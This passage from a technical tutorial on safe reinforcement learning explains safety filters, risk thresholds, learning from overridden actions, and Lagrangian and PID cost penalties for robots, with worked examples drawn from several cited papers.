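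After a strong push, a robot trained with FAITH gives up its balance and falls away from the person, which explains the lower return. Falling does not count as unsafe because the constraint protects only the person. FAITH was safe in about 38 more episodes than the strictest conventional filter, a difference small enough to be chance. The published error ranges describe variation between episodes, so they don't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking. The reward also penalises hard contacts, especially of the head and hands, so some of the robot's own protection comes from the reward and not from the filter.

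None of these results is a guarantee, because the critic can be wrong and the weight $\lambda$ is finite. Zhang and colleagues tested only protected regions marked on the floor and did not measure how badly a collision would injure someone. The demonstrations on a real humanoid did not include failure statistics.

FAITH also offers little protection at the start of training, because the filter initially leaves proposals almost unchanged and $\lambda$ rises only as training proceeds. The safety rates in the table are for the finished controllers, whereas the failure counts for SQRL and Recovery RL are for failures during training, after pretraining. FAITH's results are therefore evidence that a learned filter can make a capable robot safe, but not that the robot could have learned safely outside a simulator.

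### What to do when no action is acceptable

If no action meets the threshold, masking leaves no action to choose and projection has no solution. The filter therefore needs another rule for this case, and that rule matters because the agent is then in the most danger.

The simplest option is to take the action with the lowest estimated risk. RCRL does this in its safety mode, and SQRL does it among the actions it has drawn. With continuous actions, however, the algorithm may not have drawn an acceptable action even if one exists. If 99% of the policy's proposals are unacceptable, a hundred independent draws contain no acceptable action 37% of the time. Drawing some actions from a cautious policy or from the whole range of actions would make this less likely.

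A fallback policy avoids the search, but someone must design or train it for exactly these situations. Recovery RL's results show how hard that can be when objects touch each other. A filter that plans several steps ahead can also store its last successful plan. Krasowski and colleagues describe filters that follow the stored plan when they cannot find a new one, until the agent reaches a region where a known controller can keep it safe.

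FAITH needs no separate rule. When every action has a predicted harm above the limit, its loss still has a minimum, which balances closeness to the proposal against predicted harm. Let $a_\lambda$ be the action that minimises the loss and $a_Q$ the least harmful action. Since $a_\lambda$ has the lowest loss,

$$\lVert a_\lambda - a \rVert^2 + \lambda Q_h(s,a_\lambda) \;\le\; \lVert a_Q - a \rVert^2 + \lambda Q_h(s,a_Q)$$

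The margin $\delta$ appears on both sides and cancels. Dropping the first term and rearranging gives

$$Q_h(s,a_\lambda) - Q_h(s,a_Q) \;\le\; \frac{D^2}{\lambda}$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two actions. The excess harm therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\lambda$. Suppose the delivery robot can no longer avoid a collision, and the predicted harm is $0.3 + 0.2a$. Full reverse is best, with a harm of 0.1. If the policy proposes a speed of 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 10, the robot reverses gently at −0.2, with a harm of 0.26. At $\lambda = 18$ it reverses at full speed.

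The bound becomes weaker as the number of joints grows. If each of 29 joint commands can range from −1 to 1, then $D^2$ is 116, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 requires a $\lambda$ of 11,600. The actual gap can be far smaller, as with the delivery robot. The bound also assumes that the filter finds the minimum of its loss, which a trained network only approximates. It applies only to predicted harm, so it does not protect against errors in the critic.

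In the double integrator, almost every episode from a safe start ended in a violation when $\lambda$ was a quarter of the chosen value. Doubling $\lambda$ preserved full safety and lowered the return only slightly. Setting the weight $\lambda$ too high therefore seems much less harmful than setting it too low.

### Choosing the threshold

Small risks per decision add up over an episode, as the bridge example showed. If each of $n$ independent decisions fails with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure is $1-(1-p)^n$.

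| Decisions | Total risk at 1% per decision | Risk per decision for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.001% |

An engineer who wants a total risk of about 1% over 100 decisions therefore needs a threshold of about 0.01%. This calculation applies when the risk estimate is the probability that the current action immediately causes a failure. Even if the decisions are not independent, the total risk cannot exceed the number of decisions times the risk per decision.

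Most safety critics estimate risk over several future steps, so their estimates at successive steps count some of the same risk. Suppose an agent's only danger is a 1% chance of failure at step 50. A perfect critic without discounting gives a risk of 1% at each of the first 50 steps. Treating these risks as independent would give a total of 39% instead of the true 1%. If the critic's estimate assumes the safest later behaviour, as in RCRL, it can instead be too low.

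As the previous section explained, the discount also affects how much risk the threshold allows. With SQRL's default threshold of 0.1 and discount of 0.7, an agent with a 4% chance of falling at every step has a discounted risk of 0.085. That is below the threshold, but the agent would fall within 100 steps 98% of the time. The four-legged robot fell far less often than that, so we can't infer its failure rate from the threshold.

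The threshold and the discount together determine how early the filter reacts. A failure that is certain to occur in $T$ steps has a discounted risk of $\gamma^T$, so the filter rejects an action that leads to it only when $\gamma^T$ is above the threshold. The table applies this to settings from the two 2020 papers, assuming a perfect critic.

| Setting | Discount | Threshold | Longest warning before a certain failure |
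|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL, default | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps |
| Recovery RL, maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Recovery RL, surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps |
| Recovery RL, block task with planning | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |

The block task has the highest threshold in the table but one of the longest warnings. A higher discount factor lengthens the warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a value spreads the estimated risk so widely that the critic's estimates barely differ between safe and unsafe states.

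The threshold also changes which route an agent takes. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two thresholds in the lava task, with extra noise in the agent's movements. The agent walked around the pits at a threshold of 0.05 and straight between them at 0.2.

An engineer has to try out settings and count the failures per episode, which is another reason to use a simulator or a practice environment where failures do little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both numbers during pretraining, because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned theirs for the best ratio of successes to violations on each task. Without a simulator, a robot would have real accidents during these trials, and a count of violations at the final settings would not include them.

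## What should the agent learn from when its action was overridden?

Suppose the delivery robot proposes a speed of 0.8, the filter lowers it to 0.2, and the robot earns a reward of 1. The learning algorithm has to credit that reward, which came from driving at 0.2, to either the proposed speed or the executed one. A poor choice can make the robot propose dangerous speeds more often, or fail to train it to stop proposing them.

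*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes two approaches, treating the filter as part of the environment or treating it as part of the policy. Either can work if every step of the algorithm follows the same choice, but mixing them causes problems.

### Two consistent ways to learn

If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm stores the proposed speed of 0.8. The Q-value of 0.8 is then the return that the robot can expect after proposing 0.8 with the filter in place. If $F(s,a)$ is the action that the robot executes when the policy proposes $a$, the probability of reaching the next state $s'$ becomes

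$$P_F(s' \mid s,a) = P\big(s' \mid s, F(s,a)\big)$$

The agent learns in this filtered environment as it would in any other, so a standard algorithm needs no changes. FAITH trains its task policy this way.

If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm stores the executed speed of 0.2, and the critic learns what actions are worth in the real environment. The algorithm must then evaluate the policy and the filter together. The value target has to use the next action that the robot would execute, and the actor has to maximise the value of the executed action:

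$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', F(s',a')\big), \qquad \max_\pi \; Q\big(s, F(s,\pi(s))\big)$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next proposal.

Storing executed actions keeps old data valid when the filter changes. Suppose a later version of the filter lets the robot drive at 0.8. The record that driving at 0.2 earned a reward of 1 is still correct, but the record that proposing 0.8 earned 1 is out of date, because the filter no longer changes 0.8 to 0.2. This matters for off-policy algorithms with a learned filter, because the replay buffer can hold transitions from many versions of the filter. PPO largely avoids the problem by learning only from recent data.

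The table shows which combinations are consistent for an actor-critic algorithm.

| Action stored for the critic | Next action in the target | Action the actor tries to improve | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Yes |
| Executed | Filtered | Filtered | Yes |
| Executed | Unfiltered | Filtered | No, the target counts on actions that the filter will block |
| Executed | Filtered | Unfiltered | No, the actor relies on values for actions that the robot never executed |

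Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, argue for training the critic on executed actions. They show that such a critic estimates the value of the filtered policy. They also say that pairing a proposed action with the outcome of a different one generally produces data that violate the equation the critic should satisfy. This is right for values in the real environment, but it does not rule out storing proposed actions, because the same data satisfy the corresponding equation for an environment that includes the filter.

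The safety critic has to learn from executed actions in any case. Its risk estimate for a speed of 0.8 should reflect what happens when the robot drives at 0.8. If it learned from the proposed speed of 0.8 paired with the harmless outcome of driving at 0.2, its risk estimate for 0.8 would fall until the filter allowed that dangerous speed.

### What happens to a policy gradient

An example with two actions shows how each way of storing the data affects learning. The policy is a softmax, which turns a score for each action, called a logit, into probabilities. It proposes a dangerous action with probability 0.9 and a safe one with probability 0.1. The filter replaces the dangerous action with the safe one, so both proposals earn the same reward $R$.

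The simplest policy-gradient method multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the stored action. For the safe action's logit, this gradient is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$ if the algorithm stores the safe action and $-0.1$ if it stores the dangerous one. The average updates are:

| What the algorithm stores | Expected gradient on the safe action's logit |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | $0.1 \times 0.9R - 0.9 \times 0.1R = 0$ |
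| Executed action | $0.9R$ |
| Proposed action, with a penalty $c$ for each override | $0.1 \times 0.9R - 0.9 \times 0.1(R-c) = 0.09c$ |

The correct gradient here is zero. The robot always executes the safe action, so changing the logit cannot change the return. But with no gradient to change it, the policy keeps proposing the dangerous action 90% of the time, and the robot will execute that action just as often if someone later removes the filter.

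Storing the executed action gives a gradient of $0.9R$, which is wrong because the policy did not draw that action from its own probabilities. The error pushes the policy towards the safe action if $R$ is positive and towards the dangerous one if $R$ is negative, for example because each step carries a time penalty. Practical algorithms usually subtract the expected return from the reward first. With a perfect estimate of that return, the error in this example would vanish, but in general its direction depends on whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

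A penalty $c$ for each override pushes the policy towards the safe action, whatever the sign of $R$. However, the size of the push is $p(1-p)c$, where $p$ is the probability of proposing the dangerous action, so it falls from $0.09c$ at $p = 0.9$ to $0.0099c$ at $p = 0.99$. A policy that almost always proposes a blocked action therefore learns very slowly to stop proposing it.

### The matching fault in Q-learning

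In Q-learning, the fault appears in the maximum over next actions. Suppose the best permitted action in the next state has a Q-value of 0.5, while a blocked action that the agent has never tried has a Q-value of 0.9. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target is 0.45 if the maximum covers only permitted actions and 0.81 if it covers all of them. The second target is too high because it is based on an action that the filter will block.

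Ordinary Q-learning eventually corrects an overestimated action value because the agent tries the action and observes the result. If a filter blocks the action, the agent never tries it, so the overestimate can persist and spread to the values of earlier states. Krasowski and colleagues describe a form of masking for deep Q-networks, the neural-network version of Q-learning, that avoids this by taking the maximum value over permitted actions only.

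RCRL's published update includes blocked actions in the maximum. This is harmless for an untried action if the Q-table starts at zero and rewards are never negative, because the action's value stays at zero and cannot exceed the value of a permitted action. The bridge task has no negative rewards, so the fault probably did little damage there. But if the agent tried an action before the filter blocked it, that action may have a high learned value, and the update will still include that value in the maximum.

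The same update would do much more harm if every step gave a reward of −1. Permitted actions would then have negative values, so an untried blocked action with a value of zero would always be the maximum. Any permitted action leading to a state with such a blocked action would have a target of $-1 + 0.9 \times 0 = -1$, however far away the goal was, so the agent could no longer tell a short route from a long one. The correct value is about −8.8 if the goal is 20 steps away.

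If the algorithm stores proposed actions, it can correctly take the maximum over all actions, including blocked ones, as long as the agent sometimes proposes the blocked ones. A blocked action's Q-value then adjusts to reflect what its replacement earns. Under masking, the agent never proposes a blocked action, so this correction never happens.

Actor-critic algorithms have to filter the next action in the target for the same reason. Kushwaha and Biron do this for every transition in a batch of 256, so each critic update requires 256 filter calculations, on top of the one for each real step.

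### When many proposals lead to the same action

With continuous actions, many dangerous proposals can lead to the same executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this action aliasing. If 0.2 is the highest acceptable speed, the delivery robot drives at 0.2 whether it proposes 0.3 or 0.9. Both proposals earn the same reward, although 0.3 is much closer to an acceptable speed.

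If the filter is part of the environment, the critic should learn the same value for every speed above 0.2. That value is correct, but the actor cannot learn from it whether to raise or lower its speed. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that this ambiguity can also bias the critic's estimates and slow learning.

If the filter is part of the policy, the same problem appears in the derivative of the filter. For projection onto a single linear constraint with normal vector $g$, a small change in a blocked proposal changes the executed action by

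$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} = I - \frac{g g^\top}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

This matrix removes any change along $g$, the direction that leads back to the acceptable actions, and keeps changes parallel to the border. A drone that proposes to fly into a wall can still learn to steer left or right along it, but it does not learn from the reward to stop pushing towards the wall. The delivery robot's action has only one dimension, so the derivative is zero. With a fallback policy, the derivative is zero in every direction because the executed action does not depend on the proposal.

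A constant penalty only partly solves this, because it is the same for proposals of 0.3 and 0.9. The robot can learn from it only if exploration noise sometimes takes a proposal below 0.2. A penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed speeds is 49 times as large for 0.9 as for 0.3, so the robot can learn from every blocked proposal to propose a lower speed.

### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

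Before 2023, researchers had not agreed on what to store. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists 13 general-purpose methods that replace or project actions and for which it reports a standard way of storing transitions. Five stored the proposed action unchanged, six added a penalty, and two stored the executed action.

They then tested the options on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a drone that can fly only in a vertical plane. The drone has six state variables and two controls, and random disturbances push it off course. They trained five algorithms on each task, with ten random seeds per algorithm: the off-policy methods TD3, SAC and DQN, and two versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for discrete actions. The filters used random replacement, projection or masking, and all relied on the same set of provably safe states, calculated from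 a model.

The table shows the four ways of storing a transition for the delivery robot, with an override penalty of 0.5. The last two columns give the drone's results, averaged over the five algorithms.

| What is stored | Entry for the robot (speed, reward) | With replacement | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (0.8, 1) | Good | Much worse than with replacement |
| Proposed action with penalty | (0.8, 0.5) | Best | Best |
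| Executed action | (0.2, 1) | Worse than proposed | Better than proposed |
| Both, if there was an override | (0.8, 0.5) and (0.2, 1) | Worse than proposed | Better than proposed |

The filters prevented every violation, while the unfiltered agents still had some after their learning had levelled off. Adding the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides for both kinds of filter, and the reward was higher than the unfiltered agents' average. A constant penalty was enough. When all agents stored the proposed action without a penalty, replacement earned more on average than projection or masking. The table leaves out masking because it produces no overrides.

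Krasowski and colleagues suggest that storing the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement because replacement usually changes the action more, so the executed action is less likely to be one the policy would choose. Suppose the robot's proposed speeds follow a bell curve with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2, and it proposes 0.4. Projection executes 0.2, only half a standard deviation from the mean. Random replacement might execute −0.7, five standard deviations away. The policy would almost never propose that speed, yet the gradient with respect to the mean is ten times as large as for 0.2.

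This explanation fits the especially strong effect for PPO, an on-policy algorithm. Action aliasing may also have contributed. Under projection, an agent that stores the proposed action learns very little about blocked speeds, so storing the executed action instead has more room to help. The benchmark does not separate these two explanations.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and storing executed actions only when the algorithm is off-policy. They warn that a penalty may need careful tuning in other environments, or may fail because the agent learns to exploit it. The penalty should also make the agent drive more slowly than necessary. Even if the best speed is 0.2, a policy with exploration noise that aims for 0.2 will sometimes propose more, so it has to aim lower to avoid the penalty.

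The results come from two small stabilisation tasks with filters that never miss a danger. A learned filter can miss dangers and overestimate the risk of harmless actions, and the penalty then trains the policy to follow those mistakes too. The override rates are also not fully comparable, because the rate for masking is based on the size of the permitted set instead of a count of changed actions.

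### Teaching the policy to anticipate the filter

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and put the distance to the filtered action directly into the policy's objective. Ju and colleagues do this for their simulated four-legged robot. They call the extra term an anticipation loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mu(s) - F(s,a) \rVert^2\big]$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action and $a$ the action that it drew. The gradient passes through the filter, which is possible because the filter has a simple formula. It requires the action to satisfy a linear constraint $g^\top a \ge b$, derived from the safety critic, and executes

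$$F(s,a) = a + \frac{\max\{0,\; b - g^\top a\}}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\; g$$

Here $\sigma$ is the disagreement within an ensemble of critics, and $\lambda_s$ sets how strictly the filter enforces the constraint. When the critics agree, this is ordinary projection. For the delivery robot, with $g = -1$ and $b = -0.2$, a proposed speed of 0.8 then falls to 0.2. If $\sigma^2/\lambda_s$ is 0.5, it falls only to 0.4. The filter corrects a dangerous action less when the critics disagree more, which seems wrong for an agent that should be careful when it knows little. The method partly offsets this by using a pessimistic average of the critics' estimates.

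The anticipation loss gives the policy a direction even where the reward does not, since the difference between the proposed and filtered actions points straight to the border. The loss can also discourage exploration. When the filter changes nothing, $F(s,a)$ is the action that the policy drew, which usually differs from the average action. With a standard deviation of 0.2, this leaves an average loss of 0.04 per control dimension. If the gradient also updates the standard deviation, the policy can reduce the loss by exploring less. A separate term in the PPO objective counteracts this by rewarding randomness.

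Ju and colleagues compared their complete method with plain PPO and with PPO plus a learned filter that looks only one step ahead. They trained the robot on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with random errors in its actions or sudden pushes. Their method kept the robot on its feet most often, and plain PPO almost always failed once the action errors became frequent. These comparisons change the critic, the filter and the training objective together, so they do not show how much the anticipation loss contributed.

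### Blending instead of switching

Cao and colleagues remove the sudden switch between the task policy and the fallback policy. Their method, AutoSafe, executes a weighted average of the two actions:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\, a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the border of the safe region. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1, the executed action still depends on the proposal, so the actor still receives a gradient, scaled by $1-\lambda$. The variance of the exploration noise is scaled by $(1-\lambda)^2$. At $\lambda = 1/2$, the gradient is half as large and the variance a quarter as large. AutoSafe trains both its critic and its actor on executed actions, so it consistently treats the filter as part of the policy.

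The formula for the weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)}-1}{e^p-1}$$

where $\Delta$ is the remaining safety margin, from 1 in the interior to 0 at the border, and $p$ determines how late the fallback policy gains influence. With half the margin left, $\lambda$ is 0.38 for $p=1$ but only 0.08 for $p=5$. The algorithm learns $p$ together with the task policy, to maximise return. In an experiment where the fallback policy steered away from the goal, $p$ rose and the fallback lost influence. The reward learner can thus weaken the early caution, but not the rule at the border, where the fallback always takes full control.

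AutoSafe's fallback policy and safety margin come from a model of the system, so, like the filters in the benchmark, it needs more prior knowledge than a learned safety critic. Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with seven other methods over five random seeds. The table shows the most informative comparison, which is with hard switching and SAC. Hard switching also uses a certified fallback policy but changes to it all at once. SAC, the off-policy algorithm behind AutoSafe, has no safety mechanism.

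| Task | SAC: return | SAC: violations | Hard switching: return | Hard switching: violations | AutoSafe: return | AutoSafe: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 478.6 | 74.4 | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −155.0 | 24.4 | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 0.6 | 2,437.2 | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 601.5 | 1,895.6 | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

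AutoSafe had no violations in any task. It earned a far higher return than hard switching on the drone, but hard switching did slightly better at controlling glucose, and the difference on the four-legged robot was small compared with the variation between seeds. Smooth blending also intervenes earlier than hard switching, so some of the improvement may come from earlier intervention rather than better gradients.

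In a second experiment, a cart had to balance a pole at a target position while the fallback policy always pulled it back to the centre. When the target was 10 or 20 centimetres away, the override rate under hard switching stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's error rose sharply at about the same time. With blending, the influence of the fallback policy kept falling. Cao and colleagues infer that when overrides are frequent, the critic has to estimate the value of actions that the robot never executes. They also trained AutoSafe on a real cart-pole in three runs, with a small onboard computer sending 50 commands per second. The return improved without any loss of safety.

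### Learning the filter and the policy in turns

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) introduces Dyna-SAuR, an algorithm that trains the task policy to maximize the expected return of the filtered policy. It also learns the filter, entirely inside a learned model of the environment. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state, and their disagreement shows where the model is unreliable. The filter receives a reward of 1 for every step that avoids both failures and unreliable regions, and a large negative reward when it enters either.

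A second policy chooses a boundary for each state, and the filter projects each proposed action onto the permitted side. This policy outputs a vector $u$ whose direction determines which side is permitted and whose length, between 0 and 1, determines how much the filter forbids. For the delivery robot, $u = -0.4$ permits all speeds from −1 to 0.2, or 60% of the range. Training also penalises the length of $u$ to keep the filter from forbidding more than necessary.

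The algorithm then trains the task policy with the new filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment. The new data make the model reliable in more places, so the next filter can be less strict. Eisele and colleagues retrain both policies from scratch in every round to avoid getting stuck with a poor solution. Retraining also keeps the new task policy from carrying over behavior learned under an older, stricter filter.

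On a cart-pole that had to reach a goal and on a simulated two-legged walker, Dyna-SAuR matched or exceeded the returns of established safe-learning methods with at least a hundred times fewer failures during training. It needs data from the environment before it can train the first filter. Its results also depend on the learned model, so they do not show that a model-free agent could reach the same safety by storing its transitions differently.

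### Training the critic on executed actions

Kushwaha and Biron also project proposals with a learned model, but theirs is linear. This Koopman model adds 32 nonlinear features to the state variables so that a linear formula can approximate the system's nonlinear motion. The filter adds a safety margin that covers 95% of the model's errors on separate test data. The critic treats this filter as part of the policy, but the actor maximises the critic's value for the unfiltered proposal. The critic has no data on proposals that the filter would change, so it can only extrapolate. A penalty on proposals that violate the constraint reduces this problem but may not remove it. Suppose the critic has learned that the delivery robot's return rises by 1 for each unit of speed up to 0.2, and extrapolates this to higher speeds. With a squared penalty on speed above 0.2 and the paper's weight of 1, the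 best proposal is 0.7. The actor will then keep proposing 0.7, and the filter will keep lowering it to 0.2.

In a cart-pole balancing task, Kushwaha and Biron report no violations with the filter, compared with 23% of steps for unfiltered SAC, and practically the same return. Other numbers in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. The cart must stay within 0.2 metres of the centre, so its distance to the nearest limit can't exceed 0.2, but the reported minimum margin is about 1.94. The average safety cost is 9.6 both with and without the filter. Unless the margin is in different units, the filter may have enforced a much wider limit than the stated one.

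The method did worse on a simulated walker with a speed limit. The linear model could not predict the sudden changes when a foot hits the ground, and the robot broke the limit in 37% of steps, compared with 78% for unfiltered SAC. A Lagrangian method broke it in only 3% and earned a slightly higher return than the filtered agent. In a single run, Kushwaha and Biron tried a stricter filter, which overrode 85% of the actions. Violations fell to 6.7%, but the average return dropped from 2,607 to about 26 because the robot never learned to walk properly.

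## How can the risk estimate enter the objective as a penalty?

On Kushwaha and Biron's simulated walker, a Lagrangian method broke the speed limit far less often than a filter did, without replacing any of the policy's actions. It lowered the value of fast walking until the policy stopped choosing it. A penalty like this requires no fallback policy or search for a replacement action, but it does require a weight that sets how much reward to subtract for a given amount of risk. The right weight depends on the task, the rewards and the errors in the risk estimate.

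### The price of a shortcut

The simplest form subtracts a fixed multiple of the estimated risk from the reward:

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\hat\rho(s,a)$$

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The shortcut earns 10 on average and has a 5% risk of an accident. The detour earns 8 and has a risk of 0.1%. The robot makes one choice per trip, so it pays the penalty once. It prefers the detour if

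$$8 - 0.001\lambda > 10 - 0.05\lambda, \qquad \text{that is, if } \lambda > \frac{2}{0.049} \approx 41$$

An engineer who knew both risks might set the weight to 50. But if the risk estimate for the shortcut is only 2%, the shortcut scores 10 − 1 = 9 and the detour scores 7.95, so the robot takes the shortcut. The weight would have to exceed about 105 to prevent this. A filter with a threshold of 1% still blocks the shortcut, because it only checks whether the estimate is above the threshold.

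| Estimated risk of the shortcut | Weight needed to choose the detour | Filter with a threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | more than 41 | blocks the shortcut |
| 2% | more than 105 | blocks the shortcut |
| 0.5% | more than 500 | lets it pass |
| 0.1% or less | no weight is enough | lets it pass |

If a larger error puts the estimate at 0.5%, the shortcut passes the filter, and a task policy trained only for reward will take it on every trip. A penalty with a weight of 600 would keep the robot on the detour. But the robot would then give up 2 units of reward to avoid a third of a percentage point of risk, so it would reject many routes the engineer considers acceptable.

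The penalty weight needed also depends on the size of the rewards. If the shortcut earned 100 instead of 10, the weight would have to exceed about 1,900, while the filter's decision would stay the same. This is a practical version of Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to measuring an explosion in the same units as the yield of a chemical plant.

### Double counting

Most safety critics estimate the risk of an accident over several future steps. If a robot makes many decisions per trip, an algorithm that subtracts this estimate from the reward at every step penalizes the robot several times for the same accident.

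Suppose an accident is certain to happen in five steps, and a perfect critic without discounting gives a risk of 1 for each of the five actions before it. The total penalty is then $5\lambda$, although there is only one accident. Discounting both the critic and the return doesn't fix this. With a discount of 0.9, each of the five penalties is worth $0.9^5\lambda$, or about $0.59\lambda$, at the start. A single penalty at the time of the accident would be worth the same amount, so the total is still five times too large.

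The number of times the objective penalizes an accident depends on how early the critic predicts it. An accident predicted twenty steps ahead is penalized twenty times, while one that comes without warning is penalized once. The robot will therefore avoid slow, predictable dangers much more strongly than sudden ones, even if both are equally likely and equally bad. The engineer could reduce $\lambda$ to compensate if all accidents were weighted too heavily by the same factor, but that wouldn't correct this imbalance.

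One remedy is to charge only the probability that the current action causes an accident immediately. Another is to leave the reward alone and put the risk in the actor's objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big]$$

$Q_r$ is the expected return without any penalty, and $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the multi-step risk estimate. In the example, the accident counts only once, in $Q_{\text{risk}}$. The robot repeats this comparison at the next step, but the earlier penalty does not affect the later one because neither critic is trained on the penalised total.

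Penalizing the observed accident once, when it happens, leads to the same objective. Expectations are linear, so the value function of the reward $r - \lambda c$ is $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, where $Q_c$ is the expected cost and all three value functions use the same discount. When $\lambda$ changes, a critic trained on $r - \lambda c$ has to relearn all its values, while separate critics for $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ stay valid and only the actor has to adapt. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) keep separate critics for this reason in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

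### A weight that adjusts itself

A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight to meet a cost budget $d$. After each round of training, it measures the policy's expected cost $J_c$ and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big\}$$

The constant $K_I$ sets how fast the multiplier changes.

Suppose the risk budget for the two routes is 1% and $K_I$ is 100. The multiplier starts at zero, so the robot takes the shortcut. The shortcut's risk exceeds the budget by 0.04, so the multiplier rises by 4 per round. In the eleventh round it is 40, and the robot still takes the shortcut. In the twelfth it is 44, and the robot switches to the detour. The risk is now 0.009 below the budget, so the multiplier falls by 0.9 per round, to 43.1, 42.2, 41.3 and then 40.4. That is below 41, so the robot takes the shortcut again in the sixteenth round.

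The robot keeps switching because no single weight makes either route meet the budget exactly. In the long run it takes the shortcut in about 18% of rounds, which gives an average risk of 1%. The Lagrangian method meets its budget on average, but only after eleven rounds at five times the permitted risk, and it keeps returning to that risk. A policy that chose between the two routes at random in the same proportion would have the same average risk without the cycle.

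Cycles also occur when the policy changes gradually. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps growing as long as the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as integral control, a control engineering technique whose output depends on the accumulated error. A badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls, and they found this lag in the multipliers in their experiments. They also note that convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Many policies may therefore violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

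Their solution adds two terms:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big\{0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max\{0,\, J_k - J_{k-1}\}\big\}$$

Here $J_k$ is the cost in round $k$, $\Delta_k = J_k - d$ is the current excess, and $I_k$ is the accumulated excess, which cannot fall below zero. The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, reacts to the current excess. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, reacts to a rise in cost, even before the cost reaches the budget. Engineers call the combination PID control. The table shows how three versions of the multiplier respond to the same costs, with a budget of 25, $K_I = 0.02$ and $K_P = K_D = 0.1$. In real training, each version would also change later costs.

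| Round | Cost | Integral term only | With proportional term | With both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary multiplier peaks two rounds after the cost does. It is still 0.9 when the cost falls back under the budget, so it pushes the cost lower than necessary. With the added terms, the penalty is strongest when the cost is highest and disappears once the cost is well below the budget.

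Stooke and colleagues tested this with PPO in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot the budget in most of the environments. Raising $K_I$ removed the oscillations but also lowered the return, because the penalty then jumped between its extremes and disrupted learning. Adding the proportional term damped most of the oscillations at moderate values of $K_I$ and kept returns high. It also reduced the total violations over training in all four environments they examined, as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons.

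They make two further changes to deal with the size of the weight. First, they divide the objective by $1+\lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause huge policy updates. At a multiplier of 41, the reward supplies only 1/42 of the total weight. Second, they rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence. With this rescaling, training was almost the same when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1 or by 10. The rescaling removes much of the dependence on reward units, but it doesn't change the effect of an error in the risk estimate.

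A multiplier that responds to measured costs can partly correct such an error. If the critic estimates a 2% accident risk for the shortcut but the robot has accidents on 5% of its trips, the multiplier keeps rising until it passes 105 and the robot takes the detour. A multiplier that responds to the critic's estimate of the total risk would rise more slowly, or not at all if the estimate were below the budget. However, measured costs can correct the error only after the robot has had accidents.

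### Penalising the worst episodes

The earlier budget example showed that a limit on expected cost cannot distinguish steady small costs from rare large ones. The objective can do so by penalising conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst outcomes.

WCSAC (Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic) is a well-known method of this type. As *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, explains, its safety critic estimates both the mean $Q_c$ and the variance $V_c$ of the future cost and treats the cost as normally distributed. The average over the worst share $\alpha$ of a normal distribution is

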